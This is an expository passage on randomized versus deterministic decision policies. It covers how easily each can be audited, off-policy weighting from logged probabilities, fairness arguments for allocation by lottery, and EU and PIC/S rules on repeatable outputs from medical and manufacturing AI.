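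A deterministic policy is easier to audit if nothing else in the process is random. In the one-state problem, its cost is the same in every episode, so an auditor needs to observe only one. When the process includes chance events, this advantage can disappear or reverse. On a budget of 6 dollars, the commuter spends 12 dollars on half of all mornings under the clock rule, which involves no randomization, and 8 dollars on three mornings in four under the randomized optimum. The standard deviations are 6 dollars and about 3.5 dollars, so estimating average spending with a margin of 60 cents takes 271 mornings for the clock rule and only 91 for the randomized optimum.

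### Using recorded probabilities

Logs are more useful if they include the probability of each action as well as the action taken. An auditor of the one-state problem can then replace each step's actual cost with its expected cost. If the logged probability is 0.5 at every step, one episode is enough to find the expected total of 5. In problems with several states, this removes only part of the variation, because each action also affects which states come next. If the decision-maker instead draws one of two policies at the start of each episode, the auditor also needs to know the cost of the policy that wasn't drawn.

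Recorded probabilities also let an auditor estimate how a different policy would have done. Suppose an auditor has only the 60/40 traveller's log and wants to know what a 50/50 split would have cost. Slow trips should count for less than they do in the log and fast trips for more, so the auditor gives each slow trip a weight of $0.5/0.6$ and each fast trip a weight of $0.5/0.4$. The expected result is

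$$0.6\times\frac{0.5}{0.6}\times1+0.4\times\frac{0.5}{0.4}\times5=3,$$

which is the true average cost of a 50/50 split.

This works only for actions that the policy sometimes takes. The log can't show what medium speed would have cost, because the traveller never chooses it. A deterministic policy's log contains no direct evidence about any alternative, and a sparse optimum's log contains such evidence in at most $K$ states. By contrast, the 5% minimum that Baas and colleagues set in their clinical trials guarantees some evidence about both treatments in every state that the trial reaches. However, a single patient's weight can then be as high as 20.

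In longer episodes, the auditor has to multiply the weights of all the steps, which can make the estimates very poor. If a policy flips a fair coin at each of ten steps, only one episode in 1,024 consists entirely of risky actions. An auditor evaluating "always risky" has to rely on those few episodes and give each a weight of 1,024. If a mixture instead flips the coin once per episode, half of the episodes follow "always risky", each with a weight of 2. This makes a mixture much better for comparing the policies in it, although its average cost is harder to audit.

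### Treating like cases differently

When decisions concern people, randomization also raises a fairness problem. Two patients in the same state may receive different treatments only because of a random draw, which seems to violate the principle of treating like cases alike.

Researchers who study algorithmic fairness have also called ordinary deterministic models arbitrary. Many models may be about equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. If a developer just picks one, the result for those people depends on chance differences in training. Researchers have mostly looked for ways to make the models agree or to withhold predictions about the people they disagree on. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) review this work in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* and argue that decision-makers should often hold a lottery instead.

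Their argument comes from the philosopher John Broome. Someone has a claim to a good if fairness requires that they get it. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to either outright overrides the other's claim. A lottery at least gives both a chance, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction" of the claim. If one claim is slightly stronger, Broome finds it implausible that the other patient should have no chance, and proposes a lottery that gives better odds to patients with stronger claims.

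The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that such a lottery can itself be very unfair. Jain and colleagues illustrate this with one patient with a 99% chance of surviving if given the kidney and another with a 1% chance. If the second patient won, the outcome would be hard to defend. They therefore suggest giving some of the goods to the people with the strongest claims and allocating the rest by lottery among people near the cut-off.

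One test used Swiss data on unemployed people and assumed that a support programme had places for a quarter of them. The aim was to reach people who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year. Choosing the people with the highest predicted risk was right about 63% of the time. Giving half of the places to the people at the top of that ranking and the other half by lottery to the next-ranked group lowered this by only 0.8 percentage points.

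Another version deals with models that disagree. Jain and colleagues trained 11 models on different samples of the data. People whom every model selected received a place, and the rest entered a lottery in which their odds rose with the number of models that selected them. For one type of model, 32% of the places were assigned by lottery, at a loss of 0.2 percentage points. Such small losses weaken the practical case against lotteries, but the losses depend on how poorly the predictions distinguish people near the cut-off.

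The optimum of a CMDP is also a partial lottery, though for a different reason. Suppose a clinic sees three equally common types of patient, who gain 3, 2 and 1 from a treatment, and has enough for half of all patients on average. The table compares three ways to use it:

| Policy | Chance for gain 3 | Chance for gain 2 | Chance for gain 1 | Average gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Randomized optimum | 100% | 50% | 0% | 1.33 |
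| Lottery weighted by gain | 75% | 50% | 25% | 1.17 |
| Best deterministic policy | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |

The deterministic policy treats patients of the same type alike, but only by leaving a third of the treatments unused. Under the randomized optimum, patients of the middle type have equal chances but unequal outcomes. If the size of the gain determines the strength of a claim, only the weighted lottery meets Broome's standard, because the other two policies give some patients no chance. The weighted lottery needs three extra actions, two more than the sparse optimum, but still does better than the deterministic policy.

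Broome's argument supports lotteries in general more than it supports the randomized optimum. In the optimum, the middle group's chance of treatment depends on how much is left over, so a slightly larger supply would raise that chance without changing anyone's claim.

Whether two cases are alike also depends on how much information the state includes. Jain and colleagues report that in a standard dataset for predicting income, 95% of people have recorded features that occur among both high and low earners. People in the same state may therefore have quite different claims, based on information the model leaves out. This is a reason to be wary of fixed decisions, but also to let a doctor look more closely before anyone randomizes.

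Lotteries can also prevent the same people from losing every time. Suppose three employers each interview a quarter of the same applicants. If all of them use the same ranking, 75% of applicants get no interview. If they hold separate lotteries with equal chances, only about 42% ($0.75^3$) get none. These draws must be independent, whereas agents on a team may need to share a draw to coordinate. In simulations with more than two decision-makers, Jain and colleagues found that a partial lottery that reduced expected utility by 2% also reduced the share of people rejected everywhere by more than 20%.

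Jain and colleagues limit their argument to scarce goods. They consider it unfair to randomize verdicts in criminal trials, because a court has to judge each defendant separately, without comparing defendants' claims. The argument therefore gives little support to a policy that randomizes when there is enough for everyone.

### Rules on repeatable outputs

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) requires medical device software to ensure "repeatability, reliability and performance in line with their intended use". The clause doesn't define repeatability or mention randomization. A program that gave identical patients different doses at random would be hard to reconcile with it, but random assignment is the intended use of software that assigns patients in a randomized trial. For devices that emit hazardous radiation, the European Union requires the relevant settings to be reproducible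 only "within an acceptable tolerance".

A draft on the manufacture of medicines, *Annex 22* from PIC/S, an international scheme for cooperation between inspectorates, is much stricter. It covers trained AI models in critical applications, where errors could directly affect patients, product quality or data integrity. It applies only to models that always give identical outputs for identical inputs. Models with probabilistic outputs "should not be used" in these applications.

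The draft might not apply to every randomized policy. It probably excludes a policy computed by a linear program with known probabilities, because that is not a trained model, but it would cover a policy that an agent learned from experience. If the seed counts as an input, identical inputs give identical outputs. If the manufacturer draws one policy from a mixture before installing it, the installed policy is deterministic. The draft doesn't mention seeds or mixtures, so it is hard to know whether inspectors would accept either argument.

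The draft requires enough test data for "adequate statistical confidence" even for deterministic models. An auditor of the commuter's clock rule would also need enough data for that confidence.

The ban may change. The European Commission and PIC/S consulted on the draft in 2025 and received about 1,300 comments. According to Pharmaceutical Online, it was still a draft in early November 2026, and the final version was expected by the end of the year. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) held a workshop on the draft in the summer of 2026. The workshop announcement, *Good manufacturing practice*, includes a question for experts about how the annex could accommodate adaptive and probabilistic models.

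Klimas, in *Validating Artificial Intelligence with Probabilistic Output*, replies to the draft by asking whether we apply the same standard to AI as to people, whose decisions also vary. When a manufacturer tests a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision, PIC/S wants the manufacturer to monitor that person's consistency, as for any other manual process. A randomized policy with published probabilities and a committed seed would be easier to monitor than a person, because an auditor can check every draw.
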